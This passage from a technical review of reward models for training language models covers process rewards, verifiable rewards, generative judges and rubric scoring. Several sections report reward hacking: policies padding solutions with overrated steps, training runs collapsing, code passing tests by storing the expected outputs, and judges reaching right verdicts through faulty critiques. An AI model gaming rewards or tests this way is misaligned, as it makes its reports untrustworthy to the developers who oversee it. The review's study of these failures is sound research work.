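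Zhang and colleagues responded by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, yet the resulting model did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Models trained on a larger dataset built this way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The gain in choosing answers was much smaller, with the larger model right 69.3% of the time and an outcome reward model of the same size right 68.9%. Better error-finding is therefore valuable mainly when people will read the reasoning as well as the answer.

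### Step rewards from outcome labels

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) gets step scores without labelling steps at all. It uses the same kind of implicit reward as DPO, the log ratio between a trained model π and a reference model ρ. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the reward splits in the same way:

β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) = sum over tokens t of β log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / ρ(y_t | x, y_<t))

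Here y_<t means the tokens before token t. Developers train π so that the total predicts whether the answer is right, then look at how much each step contributes to it. Suppose the five steps of a solution contribute 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, −2.1 and −0.2. The total is −1.0, which the logistic function converts to a 27% chance of a right answer. The fourth step looks like the mistake. Adding the Math-Shepherd step labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

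PRIME, a 2025 method, applies this during reinforcement learning. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, the policy answers a batch of problems and an automatic check grades the answers. PRIME keeps the problems that received both right and wrong answers, updates the implicit reward model on those grades, and uses its token-level scores to train the policy. Because the reward model keeps learning from the current policy's responses, it stays up to date without the new human labels this otherwise required. According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), PRIME works only where outcomes are either right or wrong.

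A weakness of implicit reward models is that their training loss depends only on a solution's total reward, so the labels don't determine how that total is divided among tokens. The division instead reflects which tokens tend to appear in successful solutions. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained an implicit reward model on 197,000 outcome-labelled solutions, and it scored only 41.5 on ProcessBench.

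Their own method, TIPS, uses outcome labels differently. A language model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step, and then predicts whether the answer is right. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, and GRPO reinforces the whole text accordingly. Checking the steps carefully should improve the predictions, so training should favour it even though the step labels receive no reward of their own. Training on 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, prompted as judges, scored about 79, and OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. When a model output its labels without written reasoning, training raised its score by only 0.7 points.

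Fan and colleagues support the method with an inequality from information theory. Let D be the true outcome, Y the true step labels, R what the model has gathered before it reasons, and e its final error rate. Then:

information about Y in the reasoning ≥ H(D|R) − H(e) − H(D|Y, R)

H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose both verdicts are equally likely before the reasoning (1 bit), the final error rate is 10% (0.47 bits), and the step labels would fully determine the outcome (0 bits). The reasoning must then provide at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. This guarantee is weak because finding the first error among eight equally likely places takes 3 bits, and a text that stated only the verdict, with the same error rate, would also satisfy the inequality. The evidence that TIPS locates errors therefore comes from the benchmark results.

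Those results depend on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its step labels got worse, apparently because it had found a shortcut for predicting them. Gains were also smaller on multi-turn tool-use tasks, where the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, in which case no single step is clearly wrong. As in the Qwen experiments, getting better at finding errors barely helped the model choose answers. Its picks from eight solutions were right 73.3% of the time after training, up from 72.8%.

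### Step rewards under training pressure

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge these models by what happens to a policy trained on them. This is a harder test than checking how well the models rank solutions. Reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards of later steps, so a policy can increase its total by repeating any kind of step that the reward model overrates. If each harmless restatement of the problem gets a reward of 0.9, five restatements add 4.5 to a solution's total and twenty add 18. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* cites this summing as the reason for PURE, which transforms the step rewards before using them.

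Such training can still collapse. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used PURE's code to train policies on step rewards, both alone and combined with answer checks. For runs where reward hacking set in, it reports results from the last checkpoint saved before the hacking began. One run that combined both rewards failed before saving a checkpoint.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace the learned reward with a verifiable one, which comes from a program that compares a response with a known answer or runs a test on it. The Allen Institute for AI gave this approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when it released its Tülu 3 models in 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's training of two reasoning models.

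The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning. On math problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could extract it and compare it with the correct one. On programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, checked that the model had placed its reasoning between the required tags, but neither reward scored the reasoning itself.

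Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million solutions in all. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The solutions grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although it was not explicitly rewarded for either.

DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using neural reward models here, whether they scored outcomes or steps. It had observed that policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek did not present a direct comparison on the same problems, but its first reason is consistent with the overoptimization experiments and the collapsed runs on step rewards. Process reward models have mostly succeeded at selecting solutions or in much smaller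 training runs, such as Math-Shepherd's. After that training, the Math-Shepherd reward model was already worse than majority voting at choosing among the improved policy's MATH solutions, with 41.1% correct against 42.3%.

### What automatic checks miss

A check with a poor rule can reject correct answers or accept incorrect ones. A matcher that looks for "0.5" may reject "1/2", and a program can pass a fixed set of tests by storing the expected outputs. Even a perfect matcher checks only the answer, so it accepts Solution C and does not penalize unclear reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its second model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the right language, but this slightly lowered performance.

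Checks that return only right or wrong give no credit for partial work. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the correctness check, even if some solutions were nearly right. When the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 solutions are wrong in 85% of groups. Slow checks are also a problem. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took so long, and R1 was not much better at it than the company's previous model.

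Many tasks have no such check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks, where several outcomes may be acceptable and quality depends on context or later consequences.

DeepSeek itself went back to learned rewards for general requests. It trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses that its DeepSeek-V3 model had labelled, with the preferred and rejected responses balanced for length, and a safety model on 106,000 responses marked safe or unsafe. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer use led to reward hacking. That stage raised R1's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, from 62.1% to 87.6%, while mathematics and programming scores improved only slightly. A language model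 judges AlpacaEval, so some of that gain may reflect that model's biases.

### Learned rewards for agents

Agent tasks lie between these cases. Whether an agent has changed a setting or edited a spreadsheet correctly is a matter of fact, but someone has to write a script to check each task. The script also returns a single verdict after dozens of actions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, combined such scripts with a learned reward for each step. For step i of an attempt, the policy's reward is:

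R_i = O + average of S_i1, S_i2 and S_i3

O is 1 if the script finds that the attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. Each S is a separate verdict on the step, either 1 (approve) or −1 (reject), given by a language model that reasons before it answers. In a failed attempt, a step with three approvals gets −1 + 1 = 0, while a step with one approval and two rejections gets −1 − 0.33 = −1.33. Useful actions in a failed attempt are therefore penalised less than harmful ones.

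The reward model learns at the same time. Each verdict receives a reward of R_i × S, so in the second case a rejection receives 1.33 and an approval receives −1.33. The system also uses the reward model's notes on what went wrong to rewrite tasks that are too easy or too hard.

The team tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real computer desktop, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as both policy and reward model. The success rate on the kinds of task used in training rose from 40.4% to 48.3% with a fixed reward model, 49.6% when the reward model also learned, and 52.1% with rewritten tasks. On other kinds of task, it rose from 16.1% to 21.3%.

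Wang and colleagues then trained a policy on the improved reward model's step verdicts alone, and it did better than a policy trained only on the scripts' outcomes. This result goes against DeepSeek's preference for rules over learned rewards. A likely reason is that the tasks are long, so a verdict on each action provides much more information than one verdict at the end. The comparison is reported only as training curves from one project, so it doesn't establish how large or general the advantage is.

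The scripts are still necessary. R_i never has the opposite sign to O, so the reward model learned to judge steps partly from the scripts' results. The experiment supports writing scripts for some tasks and using the resulting reward model on others. The reward model's verdicts agreed with those of a stronger language model on 91.3% of steps but predicted the final outcome only 60.4% of the time, so a policy trained for longer could find many errors to exploit.

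Learned reward models are therefore still useful for long agent tasks where checking scripts are scarce or uninformative, for reasoning that has to be sound as well as reach the right answer, and for requests with no answer to check. In the first two cases, developers can still use known outcomes to train or correct the reward model. Writing, advice and most conversation have no such outcome, so the reward has to come from judging the response itself, sometimes with a written list of criteria.

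## Reward models that write a judgement before they score

A scalar reward model reads a response once and outputs a number. When it scores one of the café solutions, it can't work out 8 times 15 in writing, so it can catch the error only if it learned to recognize it in training. It gives no reasons that a person could check. Running the model again doesn't help, because the same text always gets the same number.

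Some generative reward models, like GRAM, output only a verdict. Others first write out their reasoning, which can include calculations, a list of what a good answer needs, and quotations from the response. Developers can sample several different judgements from such a model and combine them. However, writing hundreds of tokens takes far more computation than reading a response once.

### One response at a time or two

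*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies reward models by what they output and by how many responses they judge together. The table shows what each kind of output allows.

| Type | Output | Reasons to inspect | Gain from repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | A number from an added layer | None | None |
| Semi-scalar | A written critique, then a number from an added layer | Yes | Small |
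| Generative | Text that contains the score or verdict | Only if the model writes them | Larger |

A pointwise model gives each response its own score. It can rate any number of responses, which suits reinforcement learning, but its written scores are coarse, so two good answers often tie at, say, 8 out of 10. A pairwise model picks the better of two responses. It doesn't need a scale that is consistent across prompts, but its choice can change when the order of the responses is swapped, and its choices still have to be converted into rewards.

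*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two ways to combine pairwise verdicts. A knockout tournament among eight responses takes seven comparisons and produces a winner, but no scores for the rest. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons and gives each response an Elo rating, which can serve as a reward. When a 32-billion-parameter judge picked the best of eight solutions to MATH problems, its pick was correct 90.3% of the time with Elo ratings and 90.0% with the tournament, so the tournament loses little accuracy if only the winner matters.

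Another option is to compare every response with one fixed reference answer. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), a judge model from ByteDance outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether one answer is better than the other, with no written reasoning. The model is run on each pair in both orders to correct for position bias, and the reward is the average probability it assigns to the policy's response being better. A response identical to the reference therefore always gets 0.5. The reward flattens as it nears 1, so a policy gains little by improving answers that already beat the reference easily.

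### From prompted judges to trained critics

The first language model judges were ordinary chat models prompted to compare or grade responses. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach, known as LLM-as-a-judge, to Zheng and colleagues (2023). GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback this way. Prompting a judge requires no training data, but it doesn't train the model to judge better.

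*Generative Verifiers* (2024) trained reward models using next-token prediction. The verifier reads a problem and a solution, reasons in writing about whether the solution is correct, and then answers "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability it assigns to "Yes", which gives more detail than the answer alone. Developers can also average this probability over several chains of reasoning. If three chains give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 0.6.

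Other researchers kept the scalar output and added text before it. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added critiques by other language models to the preference data. For a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter version of the original Llama, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 54.5% to 75.0%. Critiques from a small Llama 2 chat model reduced accuracy to 43.1%, which was worse than using no critiques.

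Critique-out-Loud (CLoud), which Ankner and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the reward model write a critique of a response before an added layer scores the response. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt CLoud, averaging the scores from eight sampled critiques raised its benchmark average by only 0.3 points. The scores barely changed between samples, even though the critiques varied a great deal.

### Principles, critiques and votes in DeepSeek-GRM

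Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University wanted a reward model that would improve with more computation at the time of judging. Their DeepSeek-GRM reads a prompt and any number of responses. It writes principles for judging that prompt, critiques the responses against them, and gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

The principles came from a preliminary experiment on difficult chat comparisons. GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote for itself. It rose to 77.8% when the team kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts. The accuracy of the weaker Gemma-2-27B rose from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filter used the correct answers to the test questions, so the experiment shows that useful principles exist, but not that a model can find them unaided.

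Training therefore aims to make the model write better principles, and it has two stages:

1. **Rejection fine-tuning.** A language model judges each example in the preference data several times. The team discards judgements that rank the wrong response first, and drops examples that the model always gets right. For harder examples, it also tries once with the correct answer in the prompt. The new model then learns to imitate the judgements that remain.
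2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model judges more examples, and GRPO rewards it with +1 if the best response gets a strictly higher score than every other, and −1 otherwise. A tie for first place therefore counts as a mistake. When there is only one response, the score must match the known one.

When hints in the first stage gave the model the answer, it sometimes skipped criticizing the responses, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage uses no hints, so the model has to reach the verdict itself.

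The team uses more computation by sampling up to 32 judgements, shuffling the responses each time, and adding up the scores. Each judgement starts from its own principles, so the total reflects several ways of judging the responses. The total is also finer-grained than a single score, since three judgements on a 10-point scale allow 28 different totals.

Some judgements are poor, so the team trained a second model, called a meta reward model, to filter them. This scalar model reads the principles and critique and estimates whether the judgement is correct. Only the better-rated half of the judgements count. In the invented example below, response A is better, and the filter keeps two of the three judgements.

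| Judgement | Main principle | Score for A | Score for B | Filter's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy | 7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Amount of detail | 4 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Answers the question asked | 8 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Total of all three | | 19 | 21 | |
| Total of 1 and 3 | | 15 | 12 | |

Two of the three judgements favour A, but B wins the plain total because the second judgement favours B by a wide margin. If that judgement is removed, A wins.

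Liu and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model from Gemma-2-27B, using the same preference data wherever the formats allowed. The benchmarks include RMB, a set of preference tests, and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which tests reward models separately on human choices from Chatbot Arena and on questions with known answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, human choices | PPE, known answers | RMB | Average |
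|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| CLoud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements with filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

DeepSeek-GRM beats the Bradley–Terry model by an average of 1.3 points with one judgement and 4.2 points with 32 filtered judgements. Eight filtered judgements already bring its average to 72.0, and the other 24 add less than a point. Written critiques made the reward model's performance more even across benchmarks, but the Bradley–Terry model still does better on both parts of PPE, even when DeepSeek-GRM uses 32 judgements.

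On RewardBench, 32 unfiltered judgements from the 27-billion-parameter model performed about as well as a single judgement from a 671-billion-parameter model, so repeated sampling can substitute for a larger model. Liu and colleagues left using DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work, so these results don't show whether training with it produces better policies.

### Three judges trained to reason

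In May 2025, J1, Reward Reasoning Models and *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the training method behind DeepSeek-R1 to judging. A preference pair has a known label, so a program can check a judge's verdict as it would check the answer to a mathematics problem. GRPO then reinforces the reasoning that led to correct verdicts.

| | RM-R1 | J1 | Reward Reasoning Models |
|---|---|---|---|
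| Training pairs | Fewer than 100,000, from public datasets | 22,000, all synthetic | About 420,000, many labelled by GPT-4o or answer checks |
| Written reasoning to imitate | 8,700 examples from stronger models | None | None |
| Reward for the judge | +1 if right, −1 if wrong | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | +1 if right, −1 if wrong |
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 70 billion | 32 billion |
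| RewardBench score | 91.4 | 93.3 | 91.2 |

RM-R1 first classifies a prompt as a chat task or a reasoning task. For reasoning tasks, it solves the problem and compares both responses with its solution. For chat tasks, it writes weighted criteria, explains the weights, and judges the responses against them. Before training as a judge, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8 on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5, which was most of the total gain. Adding the criteria and the sorting of tasks raised it to 90.8, and adding the imitation stage raised it to 91.4.

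J1 was trained without human preference labels. For 17,000 prompts from chatbot users, a language model slightly altered the instruction and answered the altered version, which gave a fluent but worse response to the original. For another 5,000 prompts, from the MATH dataset, the worse response was a solution with a wrong answer. The resulting 70-billion-parameter judge scored 72.9 on PPE's questions with known answers, compared with 66.7 for DeepSeek's Bradley–Terry model. On predicting human choices, J1 scored lower than the Bradley–Terry model, 66.3 to 68.3, although it was more than twice the size.

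Whitehouse and colleagues also used J1 to compare pairwise and pointwise judging on the same training data. The pointwise judge scores each response from 0 to 10 without seeing the other. To train it from pairs, the team had it score the two responses separately and rewarded it if the better one got the higher score. On PPE's questions with known answers, the 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge changed its verdict in 36.8% of cases when the two responses swapped places. Rewarding it only for being right in both orders reduced this to 28.7%. The pointwise judge gave both responses the same score in only 9.4% of cases. It scored the right response higher 53.8% of the time, while the pairwise judge trained with the both-orders reward was right in both orders 43.9% of the time.

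The Reward Reasoning Models most directly test whether reasoning helps, because the team also trained judges on the same data to answer immediately. At 32 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 90.9% to 98.3% but lowered it on difficult chat questions from 85.1% to 81.1%, for an overall score of 91.2 with reasoning and 90.4 without. Writing before judging clearly helps when a question has to be worked out, but on matters of tone or helpfulness, a long analysis may lead the judge to abandon a sound first impression.

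RM-R1's results are more favourable to reasoning. A version fine-tuned on the full data to output only the answer averaged 77.4 on three benchmarks, compared with 81.2 for the full method, but the two also differed in training method. Training by imitation on the same 9,000 or so examples gave a score of 76.6 with answers alone and 79.2 with answers and reasoning.

The advantage is large when the task is to choose among solutions to hard questions. The 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model picked a correct answer from 32 candidates per question 77.4% of the time, across three question sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. An older 27-billion-parameter scalar model did so 55.8% of the time, and GPT-4o 56.0%.

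The same judge also worked as a training signal. A 7-billion-parameter policy wrote eight answers to each question, and the judge compared each one with four others chosen at random. The resulting Elo ratings served as rewards for GRPO. The policy's scores on two knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose steadily, even though the training data included no reference answers.

### How judges scale as training signals

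These tests mostly measure how well a judge ranks fixed responses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) measures how a judge's size and type affect the policy it trains in creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model as the gold standard. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had more votes, and it matched the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. They then used it to relabel other stories, and trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. Half of the judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning to answer immediately, and the other half with GRPO to reason first. Each judge was then used to train a policy by online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to label.

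The gold model compared stories from different stages of all the runs, and the team converted the results to Elo ratings. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Averaging each run's five best ratings, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the policy's size and the judge's size:

| Type of judge | Gain per doubling of the policy | Gain per doubling of the judge |
|---|---|---|
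| Answers immediately | 176 Elo | 136 Elo |
| Reasons first | 119 Elo | 116 Elo |

A gain of 136 points means the gold model would prefer the new policy's story 69% of the time. The fit explains 95.2% of the variation, but it uses six coefficients for 16 runs, and Raychev and colleagues present it as a description of those runs rather than a law. The gains from individual increases in judge size differ a lot from the fitted line. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answer immediately, increasing the judge from 4 to 8 billion parameters added only 46 points, while increasing it from 8 to 14 billion added 117. Using a judge larger than the policy still helped.

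Judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but judges that scored immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Those policies had an average lead of 107 points, equivalent to winning 65% of comparisons. Within a single training run, too, a more accurate judge could train a worse policy. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained a better policy when the team stopped the judge's own training at 79.2% accuracy than when they continued to 82.3%.

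Where a judge makes mistakes probably matters as much as how often it makes them. As a policy's stories drift away from the Reddit stories that the judge learned from, the judge's reasoning may become less reliable. Raychev and colleagues did not test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that the gold model shares biases with the immediate judges, since it also answers immediately and belongs to the same Qwen3 family. When a different and larger Qwen model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred the policy trained by the immediate judge in only 42 of 80 cases. The top-rated stories were also repetitive in one setting, where 94% of those from the immediate judge's policy began with the same line.

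This experiment therefore gives weak evidence that reasoning makes a judge worse for training, but good evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor way to choose between judges.

### A verifier that runs code

A judge's written reasoning can go wrong in the same ways as the solution it is reviewing. The judge may accept a plausible but false step and carry the error forward, and language models are unreliable at long calculations. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by giving the verifier a Python interpreter and having it check each solution in two directions.

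The forward check starts from the problem and tests whether each step follows from the one before. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether it meets every condition in the problem, which can expose a missing case in an argument that otherwise reads well. In each direction, the verifier plans what to check, follows the plan, running code where useful, and answers "True" or "False". Its score is the probability of "True", and the system combines the scores from both directions.

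On the café problem, a forward check of Solution C would compute 8 × 15 and find the error in the first line. A backward check of only the final profit would miss the error, since $140 is correct.

A language model first played both roles to produce examples, and the team kept those that ended in the correct verdict. The team then trained a single 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 15,000 of these examples, followed by 50,000 more with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The table shows how often different verifiers picked a correct answer from 128 solutions.

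| Verifier | MATH sample | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (scalar) | 53.8% | 87.6% | 36.7% |
| INF-ORM, 70B (scalar) | 55.4% | 91.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen process reward model, 7B | 70.2% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning without the new training | 72.4% | 92.2% | 36.7% |
| AgentV-RL, 4B | 79.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize a lead of up to 25.2 points over scalar reward models, which matches the gap to Skywork-Reward-V2 on the MATH sample. Most of that lead comes from the starting model, which was already 18.6 points ahead when it simply reasoned about each solution. Training and tools added the other 6.6. The process reward model remained ahead on the easier GSM8K problems, and AgentV-RL led it on AIME by only two of 30 problems.

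### Right verdicts from wrong critiques

A written judgement may not show why a response scored well, because the training methods above reward only the verdict, and with two options a judge can be right by luck. Suppose a judge finds sound reasons for 60 pairs out of 100 and guesses on the other 40. It will get about 80 right, 20 of them by luck, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning in those 20 as strongly as in the other 60. Lucky guesses are rarer in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom gives the right number.

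Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured the problem on HelpSteer3 pairs for which annotators had explained their choices. When a judge's verdict was right, they checked whether its critique made the same main points as the annotator's explanation. It did not in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. These rates may be somewhat too high, because a judge can make a valid point that the annotator left out.

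In an example from RM-R1's showcase, the judge compared two lists of sickle-cell disease symptoms. It gave accuracy the highest weight and marked one list down for including vision loss, which it called atypical. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss. The judge still chose the response labelled as better, so training would have given this critique full reward.

Wang and colleagues add a reward for the critique itself. A language model extracts the main points from the human critique and the judge's critique and measures their overlap with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two proportions. One is the share of the judge's points that match a human point, and the other is the share of human points that the judge found. The judge's reward is then:

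- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the F1 score is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the F1 score is above 0.5

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique counts. If the annotator made three main points and the judge made four, and two points match, then the matches cover 50% of the judge's points and 67% of the annotator's. The F1 score is 0.57, so the judge receives the bonus.

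On 49 hand-checked critiques, GPT-5 mini was right 86% of the time when it measured a critique's overlap with a human one. It was right only 49% of the time with the simpler method of asking whether the critique was sound, without showing it the human one. The human critique evidently supplies knowledge that the model lacks.

Few datasets include written human critiques, so the team trained a scalar model on the examples that have them and used it to predict the reward for the rest. They kept updating this model during the judge's training, because its predictions became less accurate as the judge's writing changed. The model resembles DeepSeek's filter, but it shapes how the judge learns instead of selecting among finished judgements.

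The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for one trained on the same data with rewards for verdicts alone. (The paper's summary figure for the new judge is 64.8%, but its seven individual scores average 63.4%.) The effect was larger when each judge was used to train a policy for 100 steps of GRPO. In comparisons judged by four language models, the new judge's policy won 52% of the time and the other policy won 39%. The new judge's policy also gave shorter answers. Computing the critique reward made each step of the judge's training take 26% longer.

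The method shifts work back to people, who have to write down their reasons as well as choose. It also rewards models for matching what annotators wrote, including any mistakes. *EnGRICH* (2026) also trains generative reward models with human critiques. To compare a model's critique with a human one, it first splits the model's critique into separate claims, each with a supporting quotation. The model that does the splitting isn't shown the human critique, so it can't tailor the claims to fit.

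### Whether the writing is worth its cost

Developers may not need a written judgement if a small scalar model trained on good data ranks responses just as well. On Wang and colleagues' seven benchmarks, three scalar models with 8 billion parameters averaged between 65.7% and 68.7%, while three specialized generative models of about the same size averaged between 57.6% and 63.4%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the generative models started from a Qwen model specialized in reasoning, which scored only 52.1% before training. But on RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 92.8, compared with 83.9 for the best RM-R1 model, which is four times its size, and 82.7 for J1, which is nearly nine times its size.

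Generative reward models improve more with size than scalar ones. On the same seven benchmarks, the score of Wang and colleagues' judge rose from 63.4% at 7 billion parameters to 73.0% at 32 billion. The best 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 68.7% and a 70-billion-parameter one only 71.8%, although different teams trained those two scalar models on different data.

The difference in compute is large in reinforcement learning, where every response needs a reward. For eight responses to one prompt, a scalar model reads eight texts, while the Reward Reasoning Models' scheme makes 32 comparisons. If each comparison took about 500 tokens, the typical length of J1's pairwise reasoning, the judge would write about 16,000 tokens. If the policy's answers were also 500 tokens long, the judge would write four times as much as the policy.

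The extra computation is easiest to justify for problems where errors are hard to find, as in AgentV-RL's mathematics tests. The case is weaker for ordinary chat, since DeepSeek's Bradley–Terry model predicted human choices better than J1 or DeepSeek-GRM did, and reasoning made the larger Reward Reasoning Model less accurate on difficult chat questions.

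## Scoring against written criteria

If a scalar reward model scores one medical answer 1.2 and another 0.4, the numbers don't show whether the first answer is more accurate, better organized or just longer. Developers who suspect a bias have to test for it, collect new comparisons and retrain the model. A generative reward model gives reasons, but it may judge one response mainly on accuracy and the next mainly on tone.

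A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good response, often with a weight for each. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational testing. They distinguish rubrics that rate several broad qualities on a scale from "atomic" ones, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. A developer can read the criteria, see which ones a response failed, and rewrite a bad criterion without retraining a reward model. Constitutional AI drew on one short list of principles for every harmful prompt, while DeepSeek-GRM generates new principles for each judgement. Most of the rubrics described here are written for one prompt and then applied to every response to it.

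### The weighted sum

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric with k criteria into a reward. If c_j is 1 when the response meets criterion j and 0 when it does not, and w_j is the weight of that criterion, then:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Dividing by the total weight puts scores on the same scale, from 0 to 1, whether a prompt's rubric is long or short. If the only criterion is that the response matches a known answer, the formula gives an ordinary verifiable reward.

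Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The criteria and answers below are invented, but Gunjal and colleagues used the same weights for essential, important and optional criteria and for pitfalls (mistakes to avoid).

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
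| Suggests a safer painkiller, such as acetaminophen (important) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains how ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely (optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids telling the user to skip a dose of warfarin (pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 |

Answer A scores higher on the rubric, though a reward model biased towards detail might score Answer B higher because it is more detailed. Anyone who disagrees with the rubric's ranking can point to the criterion or weight responsible.

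### Rubrics for medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the science ones, both from reference answers. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, GPT-4o mini graded them, and GRPO used the grades to update the Qwen model.

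The team tried two ways of grading. In the explicit version, the judge checks each criterion separately and the formula combines the results. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. The baselines were rating with no rubric, rating with only the reference answer for comparison, and grading against the same generic criteria for every prompt.

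The implicit version did best overall. Compared with a rating that used neither a rubric nor a reference answer, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Its advantage over a rating with a reference answer was small, and the generic criteria worked worse than prompt-specific ones.

HealthBench also uses rubrics, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the larger gain on HealthBench may reflect what that model tends to score highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because its questions have known answers.

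### Physicians' criteria and a model's criteria

Gunjal and colleagues also compared different rubric writers, both human and model. They used HealthBench because physicians had already written rubrics for it. They trained policies on 3,500 of its prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
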